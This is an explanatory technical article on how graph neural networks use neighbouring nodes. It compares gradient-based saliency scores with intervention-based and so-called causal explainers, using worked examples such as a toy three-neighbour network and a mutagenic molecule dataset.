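# Saliency Scores and Causal Interventions in Graph Neural Networks: Which Neighbours Drive a Prediction

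## How a graph neural network uses neighbours, and what it means for one to matter

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, which represent things, and edges, which represent relations between them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, while in a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. The model classifies a node or a whole graph by passing information along the edges, so its output for one node depends on the nodes around it.

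People who use graph neural networks often want to know which neighbours a particular prediction came from. An attribution gives each node, edge or message a score for how much it contributed. Some methods read these scores from a gradient, a learned mask or an attention weight, and such scores are called saliency scores. Other methods intervene, meaning they set part of the input or the computation to a chosen value, rerun the network and record what happens to the output. The two kinds of method can give different answers, and knowing how the network uses a neighbour helps explain why.

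### From features to a prediction

Every node starts with features, a list of numbers that describes it. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) used Cora, a citation network with 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links. Each paper's features are 1,433 numbers that record which words occur in it, and the task is to sort the papers into seven classes. The predictions in Cora are about individual nodes, while those in chemistry are more often about a property of a whole graph, such as a molecule's energy. The target is the node or graph whose prediction someone wants to explain.

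The computation in between is message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave it its usual form after noticing that at least eight published models followed the same recipe. The network keeps a state for every node, a vector $h_v$ that at first simply holds the node's features. Each layer then replaces all the states at once. For every edge from $u$ to $v$ it computes a message out of the two endpoint states and any features $e_{uv}$ of the edge itself. It aggregates the messages arriving at $v$ into one vector, by an operation that gives the same result whatever order they come in. Then it updates $v$'s state from the old state and the aggregate:

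$$m_{uv} = \text{message}(h_u, h_v, e_{uv}), \qquad m_v = \text{aggregate}\{m_{uv}\}, \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = \text{update}(h_v, m_v).$$

An undirected edge carries one message each way. The message and update functions contain learned weights that all nodes share. After the last layer, a classifier turns $v$'s state into a score for each class. If the target is a whole graph, a readout function first combines the states of all its nodes, often by adding them.

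### Three ways to combine the messages

The architectures that matter most for attribution differ mainly in how they weight messages before adding them. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) write all these architectures in one formula, with a coefficient $c_{uv}$ that multiplies the message from $u$ to $v$.

The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) sets every coefficient to 1, so the aggregate is a plain sum. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, introduced it with the layer

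$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \text{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u} h_u\Big),$$

where the sum runs over $v$'s neighbours, MLP is a small ordinary neural network and $\epsilon$ adjusts how much the node's own state counts. They preferred the sum because it loses less. Take one node whose neighbours carry 1 and 0, and another whose neighbours carry 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5 for both nodes and the maximum is 1 for both, and only the sum tells them apart. (Sums of raw numbers have blind spots too, since 1 and 1 add up to the same as a single 2. The proof that Xu and colleagues give is for a sum taken after a suitable function has transformed each state.)

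A Graph Convolutional Network (GCN), the model of Kipf and Welling, divides by the nodes' degrees. A node's degree is its number of edges, and a GCN adds one to it because each node also counts as its own neighbour. Calling the result $\tilde d$, the coefficient is

$$c_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}.$$

Suppose $v$ has three neighbours, so that $\tilde d_v = 4$. A neighbour with no other links gets the coefficient $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 4} \approx 0.35$. A neighbour with 99 links gets $1/\sqrt{100 \cdot 4} = 0.05$, about a seventh of that, regardless of its features. The division is meant to keep heavily connected nodes from dominating the others. As a side effect, the coefficient on one edge depends on which other edges exist.

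*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) proposed the Graph Attention Network (GAT) layer, which computes its coefficients from the states. A learned function gives every neighbour a score, and node $v$ again counts as one of its own neighbours. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into positive coefficients that add up to 1, so raising one neighbour's score lowers the coefficients of all the others.

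The scoring function of the original GAT has a peculiarity that went unnoticed for some years. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, set it beside a corrected version, GATv2:

$$\text{GAT: } \text{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{a}^\top[\mathbf{W}h_v \,\|\, \mathbf{W}h_u]\big) \qquad \text{GATv2: } \mathbf{a}^\top\,\text{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}[h_v \,\|\, h_u]\big)$$

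Here $\|$ joins two vectors end to end, $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ contain learned weights, and LeakyReLU is an increasing function that shrinks negative numbers. In the GAT formula, the product with $\mathbf{a}$ splits into one term from $v$ and one from $u$. The term from $v$ is the same for all of $v$'s neighbours, and neither LeakyReLU nor softmax changes the order of the scores, so the term from $u$ alone determines the neighbours' ranking. If node $p$ outranks node $q$ in one neighbourhood, it outranks $q$ in every neighbourhood that contains them both. The receiving node only affects how much the coefficients differ. This holds separately for each attention head, which is one of several copies of the mechanism that run in parallel.

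Brody and colleagues call this static attention, and they designed a task to show its limits. The model must match each of $k$ query nodes to the one of $k$ key nodes that has the same letter, and return that key node's number. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training data, whatever the value of $k$. GATv2, which applies $\mathbf{a}$ after the nonlinearity and so lets the ranking vary with the receiving node, made no errors on training or test data up to $k = 100$.

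### How far away a neighbour can be

After one layer, $v$'s state depends on $v$ and its neighbours. In the second layer, the messages from those neighbours already contain information about their own neighbours, so $v$'s state also depends on nodes two steps away. After $L$ layers, it can depend on any node up to $L$ steps away. These nodes form the receptive field of $v$.

Features of nodes outside the receptive field have no effect on the prediction. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, prove this for networks in which messages and their weights use only local information and the update works on one node at a time. An edge feature computed from a total over the whole graph would break this condition, and so would a virtual node that exchanges messages with every other node. The guarantee covers only features. The coefficient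 from $u$ to $v$ in a GCN contains $u$'s degree, so even a one-layer GCN can change its output for $v$ when $u$ gains or loses a link to some node $w$, although $w$'s features never reach $v$.

If each node has $k$ neighbours, the receptive field of an $L$-layer network can contain around $k^L$ nodes, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes. With ten neighbours per node and three layers, an attribution method has about a thousand candidates to score.

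Most nodes within a target's reach may barely affect its prediction. In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly a node's final state responds to a small change in another node's features, which is a kind of gradient score. For a GCN that averages over neighbours, and under a simplifying assumption about which units are active, they prove that the expected response to a node is proportional to the probability that a random walk from the target, taking one step per layer, ends at that node. In their example from the Google Plus social network, a walk from the dense core soon covers almost the entire graph, while a walk of the same length from the sparse fringe stays among a very small fraction of the nodes. The same number of layers can therefore give two targets very different effective neighbourhoods. Distant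 nodes have even less influence when only a few paths link two regions, because many signals then have to fit into the same few fixed-size vectors. This is called over-squashing, and *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) describes how it makes sensitivity fall rapidly with distance.

### Some causal vocabulary

A neighbour inside the receptive field *can* affect the prediction. To say that it did, we need a few terms from the study of causation, most of which we can illustrate with a citation network. Suppose a graph neural network has classified paper $v$ as "genetics", and $v$ cites a paper $u$ that contains the word "gene".

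An intervention sets a quantity from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and lets the rest of the system respond. Switching off the "gene" feature of $u$ and rerunning the network is an intervention. Finding papers in the dataset whose citations lack the word and checking how the network classified those papers is only observation, because they will differ from $v$ in many other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process of a suitably external kind, with no essential connection to human action.

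A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if $u$ had not contained the word 'gene', the network would have put $v$ in a different class". Such claims are hard to check for historical events, because the past can't be rerun, but much easier to check for a trained network. Anyone who has the network's weights can change that one feature, keep every other input the same and see whether the class changes. This shows whether the counterfactual is true, but perhaps not whether the feature caused the prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), decades of debate have cast doubt on every simple attempt to define "$c$ caused $e$" as "without $c$, no $e$".

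A confounder is a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, so they vary together. For example, a laboratory influences both which papers its members cite and what they write about, so papers from the same laboratory tend to cite one another and share a topic. Someone who sees only the papers might wrongly conclude that citing a genetics paper makes a paper be about genetics. An older definition required only association rather than influence, and roughly counted any earlier variable associated with both the cause and the effect as a confounder. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) points out that adjusting for some such variables introduces bias where there was none.

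Necessity and sufficiency apply to explanations that pick out part of the graph. The explanation subgraph is the set of edges or nodes that a method presents as the reason for a prediction, and its complement is the rest of the input graph. Necessity is the degree to which changing the explanation subgraph changes the prediction. Sufficiency is the degree to which the prediction stays the same when the complement changes. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) defines strict versions, in which every change to the explanation subgraph must change the prediction and no change to the complement may do so.

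Azzolin and colleagues also give a small example, in which a single-layer network makes a prediction for node $u_1$ in the chain $u_1 \leftarrow u_2 \leftarrow u_3 \leftarrow \dots$. We assume that the network uses plain sums, so node degrees do not affect the output. Only $u_2$'s message reaches $u_1$. The edge from $u_2$ to $u_1$ is therefore a sufficient explanation, because no change further up the chain can affect the output. It is also necessary, provided the network gives different outputs for different neighbourhoods. The whole chain is also a sufficient explanation, but trivially so, since there is no complement left to change. It is not strictly necessary, because cutting the edge from $u_4$ to $u_3$ does not change the output. Azzolin and colleagues see a general tension between the two properties, since a larger explanation is likely to be more sufficient but less necessary.

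### A target with three neighbours

One toy network is small enough to check every later idea by hand. A target $v$ has three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which carry the numbers 1, 1 and 0. There is one layer. Each neighbour's message is its number, the aggregate is the plain sum, and the update ignores $v$'s own state and caps the sum at 1:

$$y = \min(a + b + c,\ 1) = \min(1 + 1 + 0,\ 1) = 1.$$

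Real networks can compute the cap using ReLU, a standard building block that replaces negative numbers with zero, because $\min(s, 1) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$ for any sum $s$. The toy model is in effect a simplified GIN layer.

### What "which neighbour mattered?" can mean

Di Mauro and colleagues write that an attribution is meaningful "only relative to a question about the model". "Which neighbour mattered?" can mean at least three questions, only two of which are about the model.

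A neighbour can matter in the sense that changing it changes the trained model's output. To test this, someone keeps the weights fixed, alters the neighbour and reruns the network. In the toy case, that means changing $a$, $b$ or $c$ and recomputing $y$. The test also requires choosing how to make the change, for example whether to remove an edge from the graph and let the other coefficients readjust or only to block its message. The rest of this report is mainly about this effect on the trained model.

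Someone else may want to know what causes the labelled property in the world, and such a cause may have no effect on the model's output. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 small organic molecules. Its labels come from density functional theory, an approximate quantum simulation that works from the positions of the atoms and can take an hour for a single molecule. Some of the networks received only the atoms and bonds, not the positions, and still matched the simulation to within chemical accuracy on 5 of the 13 properties. Shifting one atom slightly without breaking a bond changes the simulated energy, but it cannot change the output of such a network, because the input stays the same. Similarly, deleting a bond from the input graph shows how the network responds, but it doesn't show what the molecule would do.

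We can also ask what would have changed if the model had been trained without that neighbour. In the Cora experiments, only 140 papers have labels during training, but the training procedure has access to the features of all 2,708. An unlabelled paper $u$ can therefore affect the prediction for $v$ in two ways. It can send messages when the network classifies $v$, and if it lies within the receptive field of a labelled paper, it has already helped to shape the weights. Rerunning the trained network without $u$ removes only its messages, whereas retraining without $u$ also changes the weights, which can alter the output for $v$ even when $u$ is far outside $v$'s receptive field. The effect of retraining is harder to interpret because the starting weights and parts of the training procedure are random. Two runs on identical data will usually give somewhat different networks, so a single retraining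 is not enough to determine how much of the difference is due to $u$.

Conversely, a neighbour can affect a prediction without having had any effect on training. Veličković and colleagues also tested GAT on protein networks from human tissues, using 20 graphs for training and 2 for testing that the model had never seen. Training without a test protein's neighbour would have made no difference, since that neighbour was never in the training data, but removing it at prediction time may change the output completely.

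## Causes of the model's output and causes in the world

Papers that propose a causal explainer for graph neural networks often begin by claiming that older methods based on gradients, learned masks or attention weights only pick up correlations, and that finding causes requires a method built on interventions. How much of this is right depends on whether "causes" means causes of the model's output or causes of the labelled property in the world.

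### The case against saliency scores

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, wrote that gradients "do not capture the causal influence" of an input on an output. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, brought the charge to graph networks, where gradient and attention scores, in their words, work "from an associational standpoint". Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, extend it to almost every explainer in the field. Pieced together from these papers, the argument runs:

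1. Training data contain substructures that accompany the cause of a label without causing it.
2. Gradients, masks and attention weights measure how parts of the input are associated with the output.
3. A measure of association cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanies it.
4. So an explainer has to intervene, by changing the graph and comparing outputs.

The premise about training data is sound. Behnam and Wang illustrate it with a common type of synthetic graph, in which a small motif (say, five nodes in the shape of a house) is attached to a larger base graph (say, a tree) and the motif alone determines the label. If houses mostly come attached to trees, a network can predict the label from the tree, and may well do so if the tree is easier to learn. Strictly, the confounder is whatever process puts houses and trees into the same graph, rather than the tree itself, which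 doesn't influence the house.

Gao, Yao and colleagues (2023) prove in *Rethinking Causal Relationships Learning in Graph Neural Networks* that ordinary training cannot recover the causal effect of the graph on the label when the accompanying part, which they call the "confounder", is present. The effect can be recovered if someone can set the accompanying part to each of its possible values. In the extreme case, where every house sits on a tree and every tree carries a house, more data of the same kind cannot show which of the two matters.

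### A gradient is the effect of a very small intervention

The trouble lies in the claim that saliency scores measure association. An association is a fact about a collection of cases: across many graphs, some part and some output tend to occur together. A gradient involves no collection. Anyone can compute it from the network's weights and a single input $u$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(u) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{f(u_1, \dots, u_i + \epsilon, \dots, u_n) - f(u_1, \dots, u_i, \dots, u_n)}{\epsilon}.$$

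The numerator compares two runs of the same network that differ only by an intervention, which sets $x_i$ to a slightly different value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive the gradient as the limit of an "individual causal effect" in the same paper where they deny that gradients have any causal content. Their derivation assumes that the inputs do not cause one another, which is easy to satisfy for a trained network because whoever runs it can set each input separately.

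Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, put the point more generally. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into a model. In the world, the features may cause one another, or the labelled property may cause the features. Whatever the causal relations in the world, the input numbers cause the model's output, and predicting the effect of an intervention on them requires no further causal knowledge.

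Janzing and colleagues also give an example of a truly associational attribution. Suppose a model computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, ignoring $x_2$, and the two features are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The average output is 1/2, but the output is always 1 among the data points with $x_2 = 1$, so a method that averages over those points attributes the increase to $x_2$. Shapley values average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. When they are computed with this method and both features are 1, $x_2$ receives a score of 1/4. If the method instead sets $x_2$ to 1 and draws $x_1$ from the data regardless, the average output stays at 1/2 and $x_2$ scores 0. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is also 0.

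The same goes for houses and trees. If a network's output does not depend on trees, a tree edge has a gradient of zero, however strong the correlation in the data. If a tree edge has a large gradient, the tree is a real cause of the output, because the correlation shaped the weights during training so that the output depends on that edge.

Learned masks also depend on interventions. A mask method gives each edge a fractional weight, runs the network on the weakened graph, and adjusts the weights until a few strong edges preserve the prediction. Each run is an intervention. The complaint that these scores are only correlations fits attention weights a little better, because reading one off doesn't involve changing the input or comparing outputs. But an attention weight is still a coefficient that the network used, not a correlation.

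### What survives of the complaint

Much of the criticism of gradients still holds, though little of it is about association. The effect of a tiny intervention can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that in a flat region of the function, the gradient can be zero for an input that matters. In the toy network $y = \min(a + b + c, 1)$ with inputs 1, 1 and 0, changing $a$ slightly has no effect on the output because the sum is well above the cap. Removing $a$ has no effect either, because $b$ alone reaches the cap. Any method that changes one input at a time around a single case therefore has this weakness, whether it uses gradients or deletions.

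The explainer itself can also learn correlations. Some methods train a second network on many graphs to predict which edges matter, so they don't need a new search for every target. If house edges and tree edges nearly always occur together, the second network may learn to highlight both even when the network under study uses only one. This is a risk for PGExplainer, which learns to produce masks this way, and for several explainers that their designers call causal, including Wang and colleagues' method.

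An input can affect a model's prediction without causing the predicted outcome in the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of switching one model input on or off while the others stay fixed, and calls even this effect "inherently association". In the paper's example, a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the predicted number of drownings, which is a true effect on the model but does not show that selling less ice cream would prevent drownings.

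Cheng and colleagues then prove that, under certain conditions, such a switch has a non-zero average effect if and only if the input is a direct cause in the world. The inputs must include every relevant variable and no effect of the outcome, the independencies in the data must match the causal structure, and the model must reproduce the conditional probabilities exactly. For example, if temperature is among the inputs, the output of a perfectly fitted model would not depend on ice cream sales. If some causes are unobserved but have an observed parent or effect among the inputs, false positives can appear. If an unobserved cause has neither, the average effects cannot be interpreted causally at all. The conditions are demanding, and they apply to deletion-based explainers as much as to gradients.

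Some researchers include causal relations in the world when they attribute a prediction to features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), for example, deliberately drops the separation that Janzing and colleagues insist on and uses known causal relations among the real features. Suppose a model reads only $x_2$, and $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the world. Changing $x_1$ only at the model's input doesn't affect the prediction, so Janzing and colleagues would give it no credit. Changing $x_1$ in the world would change $x_2$ and hence the prediction, so a causal Shapley value can give it some. Both answers are defensible, but the second requires a causal account of the features from outside the model.

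### A bond in a mutagenic molecule

Wang and colleagues illustrate their complaint with a dataset of 4,337 molecules, each with a label for whether it causes mutations in a bacterium. Their network is a two-layer GIN with an accuracy of 0.806. For one molecule that the GIN classifies as mutagenic, a gradient method ranks a nitrogen–carbon bond at the top. They attribute the ranking to correlation. The bond often connects to a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygens), which they take to be responsible for mutagenicity, so the bond is "spuriously correlated" with the property. As evidence, they feed fragments of the molecule to the GIN:

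| Fragment fed to the network alone | Probability of "mutagenic" |
|---|---|
| One nitrogen–carbon bond | 0.31 |
| The nitrogen–carbon bond and a carbon–carbon bond | 0.35 |
| One nitrogen–oxygen bond | 0.72 |
| Two nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 0.95 |

The gradient may be misleading, or the model may have learned a shortcut. If the GIN had learned that a nitrogen–carbon bond by itself means "mutagenic", it should assign a high probability to the bond alone. It assigns 0.31, and the carbon–carbon bond adds only 0.04. These results are evidence against that shortcut, at least in its simplest form. If the GIN had learned it, a faithful explainer should have ranked the bond first, and it would have been wrong to blame the explainer for correctly reporting a fault in the model.

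The four numbers don't show that the gradient is wrong, either. They measure sufficiency, or whether a fragment can produce the prediction alone, while the gradient measures how the output for the whole molecule responds when one bond is slightly weakened. A bond that isn't sufficient alone can still affect the prediction when the rest of the molecule is present. The nitrogen–carbon bond plausibly does so because information from an oxygen atom takes two steps to reach the carbon on the far side of the nitrogen, and the second step crosses that bond. Weakening it therefore changes what a two-layer network can represent at that carbon. Correlation alone cannot explain the ranking, since a GIN that ignored the bond would give it a gradient of zero.

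The example does not include the GIN's output for the whole molecule without the nitrogen–carbon bond. If removing the bond barely changed the output, it would be a mistake to read the gradient ranking as a ranking of removal effects. If the output fell sharply, the bond would be close to necessary for the prediction, but not sufficient. Without that test, the example shows only that the top edges of a gradient ranking need not reproduce the prediction by themselves. The fragment scores also need some caution, because a lone bond is unlike any molecule in the GIN's training data, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such inputs can distort their estimates.

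The bond probably also matters to a molecule's actual toxicity. *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* describes the toxic substructure known from the literature as the *aromatic* nitro group, meaning one bonded to a benzene-type ring. Another network seems to have learned something similar. In *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Lin, Lan and Li (2021) trained a three-layer GCN on this type of data and showed explanations for two mutagenic molecules. Explanations centred on the nitro group received low probabilities, while those with both the carbon ring and the nitro group preserved the classification. A fragment that suffices for Wang and colleagues' GIN may thus be insufficient for a different network with the same task.

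A nitro group does not guarantee that a molecule is mutagenic. Lin and colleagues found nitro groups in 596 mutagenic molecules and 97 non-mutagenic ones, so about 86% of the molecules with the group are mutagenic. The only way to find out whether a particular compound is mutagenic is to test it on living cells. *3D Pharmacophore-Based Discovery of Novel KV10.1 Inhibitors with Antiproliferative Activity* reports that two aromatic nitro compounds produced no mutagenic response in two strains of *Salmonella*, with or without enzymes that mimic metabolism, at doses the bacteria survived. To learn whether the nitro group makes another molecule mutagenic, a chemist would have to make that molecule with and without the group and test both in the same way.

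Wang and colleagues also support their argument with benchmarks, in which they keep only the 10% of edges that each explainer ranks highest and check whether the network still makes the same prediction. On the mutagenicity data, their own method, which builds up an explanation edge by edge, succeeds for 98.6% of molecules, against 56.8% for the gradient method. They conclude that causal explainers generally do better than "statistical" ones, but on scene graphs from the Visual Genome image collection, the two other explainers in their causal group succeed in 57.8% and 53.5% of cases, worse than all four of the gradient and mask methods. The benchmarks again measure sufficiency, and their method is trained with a reward for sufficiency.

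### What methods called causal compute

An estimand is the quantity a method is meant to estimate. Explainers described as "causal" have very different estimands, some of which concern the trained network much more directly than others.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate an average causal effect. They set input $x_i$ to a value $\alpha$, let the other inputs vary as they do in the data, average the output, and subtract a baseline:

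$$\text{ACE}(x_i = \alpha) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \text{baseline}.$$

Here $do$ marks an intervention, and the baseline is the same expected output averaged over all the values that $x_i$ could take. In the toy network, suppose that $b$ and $c$ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Setting $a$ to 1 gives an expected output of 1, and setting it to 0 gives 3/4, because $b$ and $c$ are both 0 a quarter of the time. If $a$ can be only 0 or 1, the baseline is 7/8 and the effect of $a = 1$ is 1/8. This effect is a property of the model, averaged over the data, and it can differ from the effect in any single case. For example, changing $a$ to 0 does not change the output for the target whose neighbours carry 1, 1 and 0.

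Chattopadhyay and colleagues see averaging over the other inputs as an advantage of their method. They contrast it with integrated gradients, a popular method that averages gradients between a baseline and the actual input. For $y = ab$ with a baseline of (2, 2), integrated gradients gives $a = 3$ a score of about 3.5 when $b = 5$ and about 51 when $b = 100$. They call this misleading, because $a$ is the same both times. But raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when $b = 5$ and 100 when $b = 100$, so someone who wants to know what mattered for one prediction has good reason to want different scores.

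Gem, the method of Lin and colleagues (2021), borrows an idea from forecasting. A variable $x$ Granger-causes $y$ if we can predict $y$ better with all available information than with everything except $x$. Gem deletes edge $e$ from graph $G$, reruns the trained network $f$ and measures how much its loss grows:

$$\Delta_e = \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(G \setminus e)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(G)\big).$$

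Behnam and Wang object that Granger causality shows only that one variable helps to predict another, not which is the cause. The objection is fair for observed data, but Gem computes its score by actually deleting part of the input, and the input is known to cause the output.

The more awkward feature is $y$, the true label. Suppose a molecule is mutagenic, the network gives that class a probability of 0.9, and without edge $e$ the probability falls to 0.6. With the usual logarithmic loss, the edge scores $\ln(0.9/0.6) \approx 0.41$. If the molecule is in fact harmless and the network gives the same probabilities, deleting the edge moves the output towards the true label, and the score becomes $\ln(0.1/0.4) \approx -1.39$. Gem discards edges whose removal does not raise the loss, so when the network makes a mistake, the explanation tends to omit the edges that drove it. The GCN in the paper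 classifies 88.5% of molecules correctly, so this matters for about one in nine. Gem's estimand thus depends on both the model and the labels in the data. *ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (2023) also invokes Granger causality but scores an edge by the change in predicted probability, which depends only on the model.

Gem adds two further steps. For molecules, it keeps only the largest connected piece of the explanation, because chemists expect the atoms in a functional group to be connected. This makes explanations more plausible but not more faithful. Gem then trains a second network to reproduce these explanations, so users see predicted removal effects.

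A successor method moves the interventions away from the edges. Lin, Lan and colleagues, in *OrphicX*, train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses a graph into a few hidden numbers and reconstructs the graph from them. They divide the hidden numbers into "causal" factors $Z_c$ and "spurious" factors $Z_s$, and train the auto-encoder so that as much information as possible flows from $Z_c$ to the prediction of the network under study. The node features $X$ are a confounder here, since they influence both the hidden factors and the prediction. OrphicX therefore uses a standard correction, the backdoor adjustment:

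$$P(y \mid do(Z_c)) = \sum_X P(y \mid Z_c, X)\,P(X).$$

In practice, OrphicX combines one graph's causal factors with node features sampled from the dataset, rebuilds graphs from them and runs the fixed network on the results. The outcome $y$ is the network's own prediction, so the estimand concerns the model. It is averaged over the data and covers only changes that the auto-encoder can express. "Spurious" therefore has an unusual meaning in OrphicX. If the network relies on trees that merely appear alongside houses, the trees still count as causal factors because they carry information to its prediction.

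CXGNN, the method of Behnam and Wang, relies least on the trained network. It builds a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable depends on its causes. The variables are the labels of the graph's nodes, and random noise represents the unknown influences of nodes and edges. For each node, CXGNN fits small neural networks to predict the node's label from this noise. It then picks the node with the highest resulting score and presents its neighbourhood as the explanation. CXGNN never runs the graph neural network it is supposed to explain, and uses at most the label that network gives to the whole graph. It intervenes only in the newly fitted model, and the quantity it estimates concerns the data.

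The evaluation has the same problem. In the synthetic graphs, a node's label is 1 if it belongs to the planted motif and 0 otherwise, so the training labels identify the motif. CXGNN recovers the exact motif in 99.4% of the graphs that attach houses to trees, compared with 2.5% for Gem and 1.4% for OrphicX. But the motif determines the labels in the data, not necessarily the network's output. If a network had learned to rely on trees, as Behnam and Wang fear, a faithful explanation would point to the tree and score zero on this test.

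### Training a network to ignore a substructure

Once we know that a network relies on trees, we may want to train a better one. A separate line of research tries to do this, often using the same causal vocabulary. *Optimizing Graph Causal Classification Models* (Job, Tao and colleagues, February 2026) introduced CCAGNN, a classifier that learns a gate $g$ with values between 0 and 1. The gate splits each node's features $x$ into a "causal" part $g \odot x$ and a "non-causal" part $(1-g) \odot x$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. During training, CCAGNN shuffles the causal parts among nodes, recombines them with the original non-causal parts, and penalizes any information that the two parts share. Job and colleagues judge the classifier by how well it classifies nodes in six datasets.

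None of this explains an existing model. CCAGNN has its own weights and makes its own predictions, so a neighbour it ignores may be decisive for the GCN that a company already uses. A good explanation of that GCN must reveal that it responds to trees, even though CCAGNN is trained not to. An explainer that left out trees because they are spurious would hide the fault that an engineer most needs to see.

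Such training doesn't always work, even when it is called "causal". Gao and colleagues built synthetic graphs in which they could control how strongly an irrelevant part was correlated with the real cause, and compared ordinary training with four causal methods. Without any such correlation or added noise, three of the four scored between 43 and 47, below the 48 for ordinary training. When the irrelevant part was correlated with the cause, the causal methods helped somewhat, but their advantage varied with the strength of the correlation. Finding out whether a particular network has stopped using trees still requires changing the trees in its input and rerunning it.

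## What gradient scores measure

Gradients are quick to compute. One backward pass through a network, the same computation that training uses, gives the derivative of an output with respect to every feature of every node. Measuring removal effects takes at least one extra run per neighbour. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore uses gradients as a substitute for deleting each node in turn. How well they substitute depends on how the derivatives are converted into a score and how the network's output changes between the actual input and the altered one.

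### From derivatives to a score for a neighbour

A neighbour has many features, and the output has a derivative with respect to each of them. A saliency map collapses these into one number per neighbour. Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, use the mean absolute derivative:

$$M_v(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_{uj}}\right|.$$

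Here $y_c$ is the network's score for the class it predicts for target $v$, $x_{uj}$ is feature $j$ of neighbour $u$, and $N$ is the number of features. They chose the mean over the squared norm used in an earlier adaptation so that a few features with large derivatives would not dominate the score.

In Cora, a word is either in a paper or not, so the derivative describes a change that no paper could undergo. The score also averages over all 1,433 words, including those the neighbour doesn't contain, so a neighbour can get a high score entirely because of words it lacks. *Reachability is not enough* (2026) uses derivatives only for continuous inputs. For discrete inputs, it makes a valid change to the node and measures the average absolute change in the score.

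The absolute value also makes a neighbour that pushes the target towards the predicted class look the same as one that pushes against it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left saliency maps out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* for this reason.

Gradient times input keeps the sign and ignores absent words:

$$\text{GI}_v(u) = \sum_{j} x_{uj}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_{uj}}.$$

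Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with a model of someone's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro would add more capital if it went into the second investment. If the person has put 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, gradient times input is 105,000 for the first and 10,000 for the second, which are the amounts each investment contributes to the capital.

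*Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method* (Xie and Lu, 2019) was an early application of this score to neighbours in a GCN. It sums the derivative over every active path from the neighbour's features to the output, and uses the class score before the final softmax because the softmax can shrink gradients. With two classes, the derivative of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the derivative of the difference between the class scores. At $p = 0.99$, that factor is about 1/25 of its value at $p = 0.5$. The factor doesn't change the ranking of one target's neighbours, but it means that scores from a confident prediction and an uncertain one aren't comparable.

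### When gradient times input equals a removal effect

Suppose we set all of $u$'s features to zero, leave the edges in place and rerun the network. If the output is linear in the features, $y = b + \sum_{u,j} \beta_{uj} x_{uj}$, it falls by $\sum_j \beta_{uj} x_{uj}$. The derivatives are the $\beta_{uj}$, so this drop is gradient times input, summed over $u$'s features. More generally, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that any attribution method satisfying three common axioms equals gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero for linear models.

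If the output is a smooth curve, we can expand it around the actual input. The removal effect is then

$$R_u = \sum_j x_{uj}\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{uj}} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} x_{uj}x_{uk}\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_{uj}\,\partial x_{uk}} + \dots$$

The first term is gradient times input, and the others depend on how the function curves as $u$'s features shrink to zero. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) likewise splits the effect of zeroing one input into a first-order term and that input's own higher-order terms.

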